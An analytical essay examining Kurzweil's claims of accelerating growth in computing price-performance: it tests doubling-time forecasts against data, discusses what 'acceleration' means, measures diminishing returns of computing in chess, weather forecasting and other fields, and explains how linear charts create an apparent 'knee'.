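*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, defended the upward bend. It added one recent graphics card to Kurzweil's chart, AMD's RX 7600, which cost $269.99 and had a peak rating of 21.4 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, and concluded that the card lay on the trend. A double exponential fitted to the chart by eye gave a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, less than half the two to three years in other recent estimates. The post estimated that by 2030 computing would become about 10 times cheaper under an ordinary exponential and about 1,000 times cheaper under the double exponential.

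The thousandfold figure does not follow from the doubling time. If 0.93 years held for seven years, the gain would be

2^(7/0.93) ≈ 180.

A thousandfold gain requires an average doubling time of 0.70 years. Kurzweil's formula, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking, gives a gain of about 260-fold for the same period. When a commenter asked how the curve could produce 1,000, the author replied that the number was a rough reading of the plot and that the gain would probably be at least a hundredfold.

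Judging the RX 7600 by eye also hid how far it falls below Kurzweil's curve. The card offers 79 trillion calculations per second per 1,000 dollars, while Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives about 10,700 trillion for 2023, more than 130 times as much. Inflation since 2001 explains less than a factor of two. On a chart that covers more than 20 powers of ten, a point can be two powers of ten below the curve and still look close to it.

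Commenters also objected to the hardware ratings. The author had added a table of 8-bit speeds that gave Nvidia's RTX 4090 card 83 trillion operations per second. One commenter replied that this was the card's speed at ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. Its specialised matrix circuits have an 8-bit rating of 661 trillion, or 1,321 trillion with a shortcut for data with many zeros. The choice of rating can move the same $1,600 card's position on the chart by a factor of 16, or four doublings. All these ratings are theoretical peaks rather than speeds achieved in use.

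Another commenter, an AI researcher who had previously designed chips, measured how long successive hundredfold gains had taken. The first took six years, from 1997 to 2003. The second took nine years, to 2012, and the third took 11, ending with the RX 7600. A hundredfold gain is 6.64 doublings, so the doubling time rose from 0.9 years to 1.4 and then to 1.7. Only four machines define these intervals, and a different choice of record-holders would change them. But each interval is longer than the last, so the line bends downward.

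The author attributes slower recent estimates to short periods that capture only one paradigm, such as the GPU, whose S-curve is flattening. A new paradigm could then restore the long-term trend. This is possible, but the commenter's 26 years already include the change from conventional processors to GPUs, and each hundredfold gain still took longer than the last.

Nordhaus's data contradict the author's further claim that, at any time in the past century, a forecast for the next decade that assumed a constant doubling time would have been too low. Progress slowed after 1975, so a forecast made then at the recent rate would have been too high. A forecast made in 2005 would also have been too high. Nordhaus's latest doubling time, 1.1 years, implies an 84,000-fold gain by 2023, well above the 11,200-fold gain Kurzweil reports.

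Two years of purchases provide an early test of the LessWrong forecasts. According to Epoch AI, AI chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024.

| Path from 2023 | Gain over two years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold by 2030 | 1.9-fold | 2.1 years |
| Constant doubling time of 0.93 years | 4.4-fold | 0.93 years |
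| Thousandfold by 2030 | 7.2-fold | 0.70 years |
| AI chips actually bought, 2023 to 2025 | 2.3-fold | 1.6 years |

The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI averages all purchases, while the post follows the best-value hardware. Even so, the result is much closer to the ordinary exponential. For a thousandfold gain from 2023 to 2030, price-performance would have to double every seven months for five years from its 2025 level. If it keeps growing at 49% a year, the gain from 2023 to 2030 will be about 16-fold, with a range of 9-fold to 35-fold across Epoch AI's confidence interval.

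### Margins and shortages

One commenter suggested that a shortage of chips, rather than slow progress, was holding price-performance down. Price-performance depends on the seller's profit margin as well as on the cost of making a chip. If the margin is a share m of the price, then

performance per dollar of price = performance per dollar of cost × (1 − m).

The commenter cited reports that 80% to 90% of the price of Nvidia's scarce AI chips was profit, so selling them near cost would raise price-performance about tenfold. Another commenter replied that the reported cost excluded research and might also leave out testing and packaging. In the year to January 2024, Nvidia had revenue of $61 billion, production and related costs of $17 billion, and research costs of $9 billion. If it had charged only the $17 billion, its customers would have got 3.6 times as much computing per dollar, but Nvidia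 would have had nothing left to pay for research.

A factor of 3.6 equals about three years of progress at Epoch AI's rate, and it would be a one-off gain. AMD, which makes the RX 7600, had much less room to cut prices because its operating profit was $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

Mixing prices with costs can create a false bend in the curve. The LessWrong table estimates that Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip from 2023, had a price of $4,730 and offered 83 billion 8-bit operations per second per dollar. Epoch AI's figure for its successor, the v6e, converts to about 450 billion, an apparent fivefold gain in little more than a year. But Google did not sell either chip at the time. The LessWrong post estimated a price partly from rental rates, which include Google's margin, while Epoch AI used what Google pays its manufacturing partners.

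The memory shortage of 2026, by contrast, pushes prices up. Memory makers can charge more in a shortage even if their own production costs have not changed, which raises costs for companies that buy memory for their AI chips. Suppose an AI chip costs $10,000 to make, including $3,000 for memory, and sells for $30,000. If memory prices double and the seller passes on only the extra $3,000, price-performance falls by 9%. If the seller keeps the same percentage margin, the price rises to $39,000 and price-performance falls by 23%. Epoch AI's sales data end in 2025, so its trend does not yet reflect the shortage.

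Only some earlier disruptions had lasting effects. Memory prices fell slowly between 1985 and 1995, which Flamm attributes to international trade disputes, and then dropped by more than 40% a year in the late 1990s. Hard-drive prices rose after floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011 and did not return to the old trend. Muehlhauser and Rieber found them still comparatively flat in 2014. A shortage can therefore hide progress temporarily or coincide with a real slowdown.

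### Which way the line has bent

Kurzweil's updated chart shows the most favourable record because it includes only the best price-performance of each period. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) notes that its data run from Konrad Zuse's Z2 computer of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e, and that the last point is about two orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's 2005 projection. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil puts the first value at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar and the last at 130 billion. That is about 54 doublings in 84 years, close to the 20 quadrillion-fold increase he cites in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*.

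The average doubling time on this chart fell slightly, from about 19.5 months between 1939 and 2005 to 16 months between 2005 and 2023. But the final point appears to count 8-bit operations. The v5e is rated at a peak of 393 trillion of them per second, which matches Kurzweil's figure if the chip cost about $3,000. If he rated the leading machine of 2005 on 32-bit arithmetic, the switch to shorter numbers contributed up to a factor of four to the gain since then. Without the full factor of four, the gain would be 2,800-fold and the doubling time 19 months, almost the same as the earlier average.

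The three readings of the record up to 2005 can now be compared with what followed.

| Reading of the record in 2005 | Gain expected by 2023 |
|---|---|
| Average post-war rate continues, doubling every 1.5 years | about 4,000-fold |
| Rate since 1995 continues, doubling every 1.1 years | about 84,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's smooth bend | about 220,000-fold |
| Kurzweil's reported gain | 11,200-fold |
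| The same gain without a fourfold change of unit | 2,800-fold |

The average post-war rate most accurately forecast the price-performance of the best hardware, with or without the correction for 8-bit arithmetic. The line is flatter than it was in the unusually fast 1990s, but it is nearly straight over the whole period since 1939. The price-performance of AI chips has doubled every 1.7 years, which is also close to the long-term rate. For desktop processors, computer memory and hard drives, the line has clearly bent downward.

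## Whether steady doubling counts as acceleration

The line on Kurzweil's updated logarithmic chart is nearly straight from 1939 to 2023, so it mostly shows steady doubling. Some writers call this acceleration because the absolute gain grows each year. Others use the word only when the percentage growth rate also rises, which would bend the line upward, so the two groups can agree on the data and still disagree about whether it shows acceleration.

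### Three meanings of acceleration

The word has three meanings in this debate:

- The absolute gain rises, so each year adds more computing than the year before. This matches the use of the word in physics, where a falling stone accelerates because it covers more distance every second.
- The proportional growth rate rises, so the doubling time shrinks.
- The yearly gain in usefulness rises, so each year's improvement does more for users than the previous year's did.

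If y is price-performance and g is its proportional growth rate, the absolute gain per year is gy. That gain changes at the rate

d²y/dt² = (g² + dg/dt) × y.

The term g² is positive whenever y is growing, so absolute gains can rise while g is constant or falling slowly.

When price-performance doubles at regular intervals, the yearly gain in usefulness rises only if each doubling adds more usefulness than the one before. If every doubling adds the same amount, usefulness grows linearly.

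Steady doubling raises absolute gains but leaves the growth rate unchanged. Absolute gains can rise even while the growth rate falls. If a quantity starts at 1 and its doubling time lengthens steadily from one year to two over ten years, it follows the curve (1 + t/10)^6.93 and reaches 122, instead of the 1,024 that yearly doubling would give. Its growth rate halves over that time, but its absolute gain rises from 0.7 a year to 42. If the doubling time instead jumped from one year to two when the quantity reached 1,024, the yearly gain would drop from 512 to 424, then rise to 600 and 848 in the following two years.

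The function y = t² adds 1, 3, 5 and 7 in its first four years, so it curves upward on a linear chart. But it flattens on a logarithmic chart because its relative growth rate is 2/t, which falls from 0.2 at t = 10 to 0.02 at t = 100.

| Path | Absolute gains | Growth rate | Gains in usefulness, if every doubling is worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | rise | constant | constant |
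| Doubling time lengthens from one year to two over a decade | rise | falls | fall |
| y = t² | rise | falls | fall |
| Doubling time shrinks | rise | rises | rise |

Absolute gains rise in every row, so they don't show whether proportional growth is speeding up or slowing down. The last two columns match because usefulness is proportional to the logarithm of y, and the logarithm's yearly gain is the growth rate. If usefulness were proportional to y itself, its gains would match the absolute gains instead.

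Desktop processors slowed in this way. Flamm's scores for general programs grew at a much lower percentage rate after 2004 than before, but from a much higher level, so processors were still gaining more than three times as much speed per year in 2016 as in 2004.

The history of the world economy has a similar turn. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists how long world output took to double each time. The time fell from 1,000 years, for the doubling that ended in the year 1000, to 15 years for the one that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer still. The essay describes the long fall in doubling times as growth that "accelerated" and calls the last two doublings the "great stagnation". Yet the world added about 50% more output per year during the 20-year doubling than during the 15-year one, so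 someone counting absolute gains could say that growth accelerated in the same period.

Jurvetson comes closer to that usage in *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024), where he describes technology's pace as exponential and credits Moore's law with "an accelerating pace of progress".

### Winston's argument

In 2010 Philip Winston, who posted on the forum LessWrong as kmeme, argued that steady doubling is not acceleration. His reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

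- When computing power doubles at regular intervals, its proportional growth rate is constant.
- A computer that is twice as fast is only incrementally more useful, judged by the applications it can run. Winston expected this to be as true in 2040 as it was in 2010.
- Steady doubling therefore adds usefulness at a steady pace, and only an upward bend on a logarithmic chart shows a speeding up.

Winston accepted that some of Kurzweil's data do bend, and that it is fair to call this acceleration. He did not think his argument ruled out a technological singularity, the point at which Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to transform human life. If machine intelligence becomes possible above some level of computing power, steady growth will eventually reach that level.

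The premise about the growth rate is true by definition, but it doesn't by itself settle whether steady doubling counts as acceleration. Someone who measures progress by absolute gains can accept it and still say that progress accelerates, because a curve that grows by a constant ratio also has rising gains. Winston needs the premise about usefulness to explain why the ratio matters more than the gain.

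Mathematics does not determine which scale Kurzweil should use. In CITP's post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Ed Felten points out that the logarithm of any exponentially growing measure grows linearly, and that the exponential of a linearly growing measure grows exponentially. He concludes that people have to decide which measure is the most natural for what they care about.

Even the test of a rising growth rate depends on what is measured. Suppose a computer's memory doubles every year, from 1 bit to 2, 4, 8 and 16. The number of patterns it can hold goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. That is a double exponential, even though the number of bits has a constant doubling time. Few buyers would say that memory is accelerating because of the patterns, but that is because they care about how much they can store, which depends on the number of bits.

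Human perception supports Winston's premise. In a comment on Felten's first post for Princeton CITP, Kevin Kenny wrote that people mostly notice proportional changes. A clerk takes perhaps a minute to make a ledger entry by hand, a couple of seconds with an adding machine, and ten milliseconds with a punched-card tabulator, which performs 100 operations per second. Those differences are huge, but no one would notice an extra 100 operations per second on a machine that already performs a billion.

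Kenny's example is good evidence against judging progress by absolute gains in raw speed, but it does not show that every doubling is equally valuable. That depends on what people do with computers, so it can be tested only by looking at particular uses.

### Chess ratings

Chess provides the best-known support for the premise. In January 2018 Felten, writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score 64% of the available points in their games. The programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Kurzweil had granted in 2003 that chess ratings rise roughly linearly as computing grows exponentially.

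A chess program gains slowly from added computing power because it searches through possible moves and replies, and the number of positions multiplies at each step. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead a million. Each extra move takes ten times as much computing, so the depth of the search grows with the logarithm of computing power. Better programs need less computing because they ignore unpromising moves, but the number of positions still multiplies.

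Felten thinks most attempts to turn computing into something people value have sharply diminishing returns. He estimated that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold without a proportional increase in anyone's happiness. Each doubling can help researchers find drugs or evaluate treatments, but he compares the resulting improvement in health to a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich.

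Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo hides an exponential improvement in quality. Felten replied by describing an equivalent scale, ExpElo, which exponentiates each Elo rating. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings predicts the same results as the difference between their Elo ratings. On the ExpElo scale, chess programs improve exponentially. Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had chosen it long before this debate, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide.

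A commenter, Sami Liedes, answered that chess results only rank players, so any number assigned to their strength is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably right for chess, but said that other tasks have clear natural measures, such as the share of images a program misidentifies.

The objection weakens chess as evidence about usefulness. An Elo rating measures the chance of winning, and the value of winning depends on the occasion. The last few points that let IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov were probably worth much more to IBM than the same number in the middle of the scale. Chess also has a ceiling. Felten cites research that puts the rating of a perfect player at about 3,600, compared with perhaps 3,500 for AlphaZero, a program by Google's DeepMind. Near the ceiling, further doublings add almost nothing on either scale.

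### Measurements in five fields

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. It fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so on that line each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by the same amount.

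| Field and measure | Improvement per tenfold increase | Improvement per doubling | Growth of computing used, per year | Implied improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo points | 242 | 73 | 38% | 34 |
| Go, Elo points | 246 | 74 | 95% | 71 |
| Three-day temperature forecast, reduction in error | 0.33 °F | 0.10 °F | 51% | 0.06 °F |
| Protein structure, score out of 100 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 145% | 2.6 |
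| BP's offshore drilling, percentage points of success | 43 | 13 | 70% | 10 |

A player rated 73 Elo points above an opponent should score about 60% against them. On this estimate, a chess program should therefore score about 60% against the same program with half the computing power, whether the two play at beginner or champion level.

The weather record is the strongest support for Winston. The average error in three-day forecasts by the US weather agency, NOAA, fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, or 0.06 °F a year, which matches the table. Computing power accounts for 94% of the variation in the error. This is partly because a forecast divides the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' width in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The blocks in the leading European model shrank from 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. By the same rule,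 that change alone would need almost 13,000 times as much computing.

The results for the other fields are less certain. The protein result comes from only five models, and the growth rate of their computing is too imprecise to rely on. For Go, computing power explains just under half of the variation. BP's figure of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing cannot describe its actual success rate. Its computing grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have raised the rate by about 230 points. Thompson and colleagues measure the gain after removing a downward trend of 14 points a year, which they attribute to the easier wells running out. More computing may well have helped BP find oil, but the size of the effect is doubtful.

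Better algorithms could also explain some of the apparent gain from computing, because both improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers test the effect of computing directly. For example, NOAA can let a calculation run for two hours instead of its usual limit of one and see whether the forecast improves. The Deep Blue team, when planning its hardware, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points, close to the figure of 242. If algorithms do account for part of the 242, each doubling of computing is worth less than the table indicates.

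### A logarithm or a weak power law

The five cases do not prove that the relationship is logarithmic. Economists usually assume a power law, in which multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by a fixed factor:

U = k × y^γ.

Here U is output, y is computing power, k is a constant and the exponent γ sets the size of the return. Thompson and colleagues fitted power laws to the same data and found exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The logarithmic curve explains 88% of the variation in chess and the power law 80%, but in Go the power law explains 63% and the logarithmic curve 49%. In protein folding and weather forecasting the two are almost equal. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the logarithmic fit explains variation in performance, while the power-law fit explains variation in the logarithm of performance.

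If computing doubles every T years and output grows as computing to the power γ, output doubles every T/γ years. With T = 2 and γ = 0.05, that is every 40 years. The absolute gains still grow, so usefulness accelerates in principle, but over 20 or 30 years the curve is hard to tell from a straight line. Winston's conclusion would then be a good approximation for a few decades.

For weather, by contrast, a power law implies that steady growth in computing would improve forecasts more and more slowly. A tenfold increase in computing would remove about 8% of the remaining error, which is 0.46 °F when the error is 5.8 °F and 0.24 °F when it is 3.0 °F. For chess and Go, the power law is harder to interpret because the Elo scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing any prediction about a game.

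AI researcher François Chollet reports a similar pattern in science. In his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, he calls the claim of exponential scientific progress "extremely dubious" and says he sees roughly linear progress in his own field and others he knows. This is weaker evidence than the weather record, because scientists have no agreed unit of progress comparable to a degree of forecast error.

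Diminishing returns would also weaken the feedback in Kurzweil's growth equations, where knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Felten considers the possibility that designing better machines is like chess, so that exponentially better designers produce only linear improvements. Intelligence would then grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, and its level would rise roughly as t × log t, barely faster than a straight line. Starting from a level of 2, growth proportional to the level would reach about 44,000 after ten units of time, while growth proportional to its natural logarithm would reach about 24. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible but acknowledges that nobody knows whether machine design works this way.

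### Uses that grow with quantity

Chess and weather forecasting are single problems on which progress gets harder, but many other uses of computers involve storing or processing more of the same thing. A disk with twice the capacity holds twice as many photographs, and twice as many computers can process twice as many separate orders in an hour. If each photograph or order were worth the same, usefulness would double with capacity, and steady doubling would bring ever larger gains.

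Michael Morehouse made a similar point in a comment on Felten's chess post. He argued that once a program plays almost perfectly, people can make as many copies of it as they like, so progress can continue by "growing out" after its play stops improving. Felten replied that nobody was making large numbers of chess machines, because nobody had much reason to want them. Morehouse thought the argument would be stronger for a machine that could pick stocks or run an economy.

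The value of extra quantity therefore depends on demand. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), described two possible results of a thousandfold improvement in computers over twenty years. Computers might do much the same things as before, very fast and at almost no cost, and their contribution to economic growth would then shrink towards zero. Or digital technology might take over more and more of the economy, as it had taken over photography and music, and the activities it took over would then improve at the pace of computing.

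His example of the second result is communications, where productivity had grown 4% or 5% a year for decades before growth jumped to 70% a year around 1990. He illustrates the jump with the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years. Reaching one megabit in that time takes growth of about 50% a year, while 70% growth would reach about seven megabits.

Quiggin expressed the choice between the two results in terms of the elasticity of demand for computation, ε, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. The amount people buy is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the price, so their total spending is proportional to p^(1−ε). When ε is 1, halving the price doubles the amount bought and leaves spending unchanged.

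The same figure determines whether each halving of the price is worth more to buyers than the last. The benefit of a price cut is roughly the cut times the quantity people buy. A cut from $100 to $50 saves $50 per unit, but the next halving saves only $25. If people buy twice as many units by then, the two cuts bring the same benefit.

| Elasticity | Spending after each halving of the price | Spending after ten halvings | Benefit of each halving |
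|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | falls 13% | one quarter | 13% smaller than the last |
| 1.0 | unchanged | unchanged | same as the last |
| 1.2 | rises 15% | four times as much | 15% larger than the last |

Winston's premise corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, if one measures usefulness by what people will pay. Under steady doubling, usefulness accelerates if the elasticity is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Quiggin called an elasticity of 1 a knife-edge, because any other value eventually makes computing either dominate the economy or become negligible within it. He suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1 if most problems came to resemble weather forecasting, but said he had not yet worked this idea through.

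A small difference in elasticity could greatly affect the economy's growth rate. Suppose computing makes up 5% of the economy and improves 41% a year, while everything else improves 1% a year. The economy's average growth is then 3% a year. If computing's share rose to 20%, the average would rise to 9%, even though computing's doubling time stayed the same and its price-performance line stayed straight.

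Quiggin judged in 2005 that the elasticity was a little above 1. Information technology's share of investment had grown a lot, but the part of the economy that mainly depended on it was still small. A commenter thought this understated the change, since computers had spread from a few government machines in the 1940s to homes, cars and phones. That spread supports an elasticity above 1, but some of it came from new inventions rather than lower prices alone. A demand curve for a fixed set of uses cannot separate the two effects.

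Another commenter, Robb Lutton, gave a reason for caution from his company's 13 years of selling image-processing software to printers. A single colour magazine page could take up 50 megabytes. The speed of the work had doubled about once a decade, because memory, disks and the connections between components improved more slowly than processors. Doubling processor speed came nowhere near doubling the number of pages processed in a given time, even though the amount of work grows with the number of pages.

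### Thresholds

In 2006 the writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve looks the same at every point. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed about the mathematics but argued that equal doublings do not have equal consequences.

Kurzweil again cites the growth of the Internet as evidence. When three doublings took its predecessor, the Arpanet, to 80,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, three doublings took the network to 80 million nodes and changed the lives of far more people. He concludes that smooth exponential growth becomes "explosive" once it reaches a level that transforms society.

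The Internet's early growth is an exception to Winston's premise. More nodes meant more people who could use the network, and each newcomer gave the existing users someone else to reach. But the number of people is limited. Going from 80 million users to 8 billion takes fewer than seven doublings. After that, growth has to come from connecting more devices or finding more uses for each person. The Internet's early history shows only that usefulness can accelerate for a while under steady doubling.

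CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* describes a different kind of threshold. In Felten's model, a program's error rate falls exponentially while the human error rate stays constant. The program adds no value until it makes fewer errors than people do. Its value then rises sharply and soon levels off, because its error rate cannot fall below zero.

Suppose people get 5% of answers wrong, and a program starts with a 40% error rate that halves every two years. Each correct answer is worth $1 and each wrong answer nothing. For the first six years, the program adds no value over using people. In the next two years, its error rate falls to 2.5%, and it adds 2.5 cents per answer. The following two years add another 1.25 cents, and all later progress can add at most 1.25 cents more. The program's error rate falls at a constant proportional rate throughout, but half of the program's eventual value arrives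 in a single two-year period.

Felten expects actual results to be somewhat better than the model predicts, since people may use a service more as it improves, and solving one task can help with others. Jurvetson gives an example in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). He writes that when computing becomes powerful enough, a science that relied on trial and error in the laboratory can turn to simulation and progress dramatically faster. He considers Moore's law a main driver in fields including drug discovery and medical imaging.

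Thresholds make usefulness rise unevenly, but Winston's conclusion about the average can still hold. If each doubling of computing allows about the same number of new uses, of about equal value, total usefulness rises in steps along a roughly straight line. It accelerates over the long run only if later doublings allow more new uses or more valuable ones. Kurzweil expects this because he places human-level machine intelligence among the later thresholds. His expectation depends on claims about intelligence and software, for which a price-performance chart provides no evidence.

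### What each meaning can support

Steady doubling is enough to make linear forecasts fail, because the absolute gains keep rising. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* reproduces Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 summary of a school of thought he called Accelerating Change, whose core claim starts from the observation that people's intuitions about change are linear. If computing doubles every two years, it grows from 1 to 32 in a decade. Someone who expects the same absolute gain in the next decade will predict 63, but if the doubling continues, the actual figure will be 1,024. The line on a logarithmic chart stays straight throughout.

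Absolute gains cannot show that the process behind the growth has changed, and they can give absurd results when the unit is vague. Kurzweil claimed that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate. CITP's *How Much Progress?* calculates that annual progress would have to grow by about 7% a year, doubling every ten years. If that growth rate had always applied, people would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before, which Felten rejects as plainly wrong.

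His comparison assumes that the ten-year doubling has held throughout history, which Kurzweil could deny. But it shows why the unit matters. If computing per dollar doubled every ten years, the gain in the last decade would equal all earlier gains combined, and nobody would find that strange. The same claim about human progress is hard to believe because it treats progress as a single quantity that can double like computing speed.

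Kurzweil's forecast for 2049 requires a rising growth rate, but under steady doubling the rate stays constant. He has good grounds for saying that computing's growth rate rose during the twentieth century, but much less support for saying that it was still rising after 2005. Even if the logarithmic chart clearly bent upward, users might not see faster gains. For example, a chess program that already plays almost perfectly can improve only slightly, however much computing power is added.

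Claims about daily life or the economy need evidence of how useful added computing is, which varies by use. Suppose the computing available to weather forecasters grew 17% a year instead of 51%. Each year might still add more computing than the year before, but three-day forecasts would improve by only about 0.02 °F a year rather than 0.06 °F. Someone renting out the same computers by the hour for separate jobs could see larger absolute gains every year if customers kept buying the extra hours without a steep fall in price.

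## Whether linear charts exaggerate the speed of progress

On a linear chart, steady doubling appears as a long, almost flat line that turns sharply upward near the right edge. Kurzweil calls this turn the knee of the curve. Critics object that the turn makes the last few years look like the start of something new. Philip Winston, who saw Kurzweil present both linear and logarithmic charts at a conference in 2008, came to think that some of the linear ones served to "hype" the idea that everything was speeding up. Kurzweil, by contrast, has complained that a linear chart can hide exponential growth.

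### The knee moves with the edge of the chart

Suppose a quantity y doubles every T years, and a chart ends in year E with the top of its axis at the final value. The height of the line in an earlier year t, as a share of full height, is

y(t)/y(E) = 2^(−(E − t)/T).

The starting value cancels out, and the calendar year affects the line's relative height only through its distance from the right edge. The line reaches 5% of full height when 2^n = 20, about 4.3 doublings before the edge. The table shows three charts of the same quantity, which doubles every two years.

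| Share of full height | Doublings before the edge | Chart ending in 2000 | Chart ending in 2020 | Chart ending in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 1987 | 2007 | 2027 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 1991 | 2011 | 2031 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1993 | 2013 | 2033 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 1996 | 2016 | 2036 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1998 | 2018 | 2038 |

A reader of the first chart would probably date the take-off to the early 1990s. On the chart ending in 2020, the take-off seems to come around 2011, and the line in 1991 is at 0.005% of full height. If the charts cover equally long periods, their curves are identical.

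Even if the knee is defined strictly, as the point where the printed line bends most sharply, its position still depends on the chart's proportions and the length of the record. For an exponential, this point is where the line's slope on the page is 1/√2, or about 0.71. On a square chart that covers 20 doublings, it is at 5.1% of full height, 4.3 doublings before the edge. On a square chart that covers 40 doublings, it is at 2.6%. Printing the 20-doubling chart twice as wide as it is tall moves the point to 10%, one doubling closer to the edge.

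The knee does show the doubling time. The gap between the 5% point and the edge is about 13 years for a quantity that doubles every three years, and 4.3 years for one that doubles every year. If growth is faster than exponential, the gap shrinks from one chart to the next, but a logarithmic chart shows such growth more directly.

### Redrawn charts

In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, Modis (2006) drew one exponential four times with different vertical scales. The knee seems to be at time 70 in the first panel, but it moves earlier as the scale expands, until it appears at time 7. Modis concluded that the position of the knee depends on what the observer considers a high value.

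Linear charts can also make a hyperbolic curve seem to explode suddenly. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* enlarges the part of a linear chart where this seems to happen, and the turn then looks gradual. A hyperbolic curve does have one special date, when it would become infinite, but the point where it seems to start exploding still depends on the chart's scale.

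Kevin Kelly had the same suspicion about the singularity in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay on The Technium that he reposted twenty years later. He argued that an exponential on a linear chart looks nearly vertical at whatever date the chart ends, so anyone at any point in a long period of exponential growth would have seen a singularity just ahead, which he called a "traveling mirage".

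Winston later illustrated this in a post called "The Singularity is Always Steep", and Kelly added the pictures to his essay. Winston assumed a doubling every year, and his first chart rises almost vertically after 30 years. The next chart extends the same curve by ten years, and the old peak is now on the flat part of the line. Ten more doublings multiply the final value by 1,024, so on a chart ten centimetres tall, the old peak is about a tenth of a millimetre above the axis. Each further extension flattens the previous peak in the same way. The last panel has a logarithmic axis, which makes the whole curve a straight line.

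An exponential curve is never vertical, so Kelly overstates one detail when he writes that the slope becomes infinite at the end point. On a square chart covering 30 doublings, the slope at the right edge is 0.693 × 30, or about 21, an angle of 87 degrees. The curve would look just as steep at the end of any other square chart covering 30 doublings.

These drawings show that a steep right edge is not evidence for or against an approaching break in history. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil said his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer can hardly see any further. He had never meant a point of infinite growth, so he could agree that exponential growth is smooth and still expect a transformation that makes later events hard to foresee, though that expectation has to rest on what machines will be able to do.

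### What the knee could mean

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that beyond the knee an exponential turns "explosive and profoundly transformative". His reply to Kelly ties this to the level at which a technology starts to change society. Such a threshold can exist even though the curve has no corner, but it has to come from something outside the curve. In an old riddle, water lilies double their area every day and cover a pond on day 30. They cover half of it on day 29 and 5% of it late on day 25. The pond's area sets the top of the scale, so the last few days matter for the other plants in it. On a chart of computing per dollar, the top of the scale is usually just the value for the latest machine.

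Steve Jurvetson, who has done much to spread Kurzweil's chart, agrees that an exponential has no knee. In a comment on his blog, he wrote that plotting the data again five years later moves the apparent knee forward five years as well.

Modis tried to locate the knee more objectively. He assumed that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and asked how far up the curve the knee had been in known cases. In 2006 he put the knee of world population in 1950, at 28% of an expected ceiling of nine billion, or in the seventeenth century, at 8%. For American oil production it was at 10%, and for the number of transistors on Intel's processors at about 3%. He inferred that a quantity never grows more than 100-fold after its knee. If the knee of computing power comes in 2045, when Kurzweil's trend reaches 6 × 10²³ operations per second, the ceiling would be around 10²⁵, far below the 10⁵⁰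 that Kurzweil forecast.

This calculation has the weakness that Modis found in Kurzweil's: it depends on an arbitrary choice of knee, so it cannot reliably estimate the ceiling. The two dates for population differ by three centuries, and he offers no way to choose between them. For transistors, he took the knee to be the level at the time of writing, both in his 2006 review and in 2012, when he put it at 12.5% of the ceiling. He acknowledged in the later work that such a definition is subjective and carries large uncertainties.

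### What linear charts hide

Kurzweil criticized linear charts in his dispute with Ilkka Tuomi, whose main objections concerned the data. Tuomi had plotted processor clock speeds on a linear axis. Kurzweil said this made the exponential trend hard to see, and he redrew the chart with a logarithmic axis.

The geometry of a linear chart supports Kurzweil, because it compresses early growth into a thin band at the bottom. If clock speeds rise from 1 to 3,000 megahertz, almost five of the eleven and a half doublings fall in the bottom 1% of the chart, where a reader cannot tell whether each took one year or five.

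The loss is greater for price-performance because the range is much wider. By Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth century, the values for every year before about 1992 would be in the bottom 1% of a linear chart that ends in 2000. The relay machines, the vacuum tubes and the disputed break of the 1940s would all look like part of a flat line along the axis, so no one could use the chart to decide whether the record bends.

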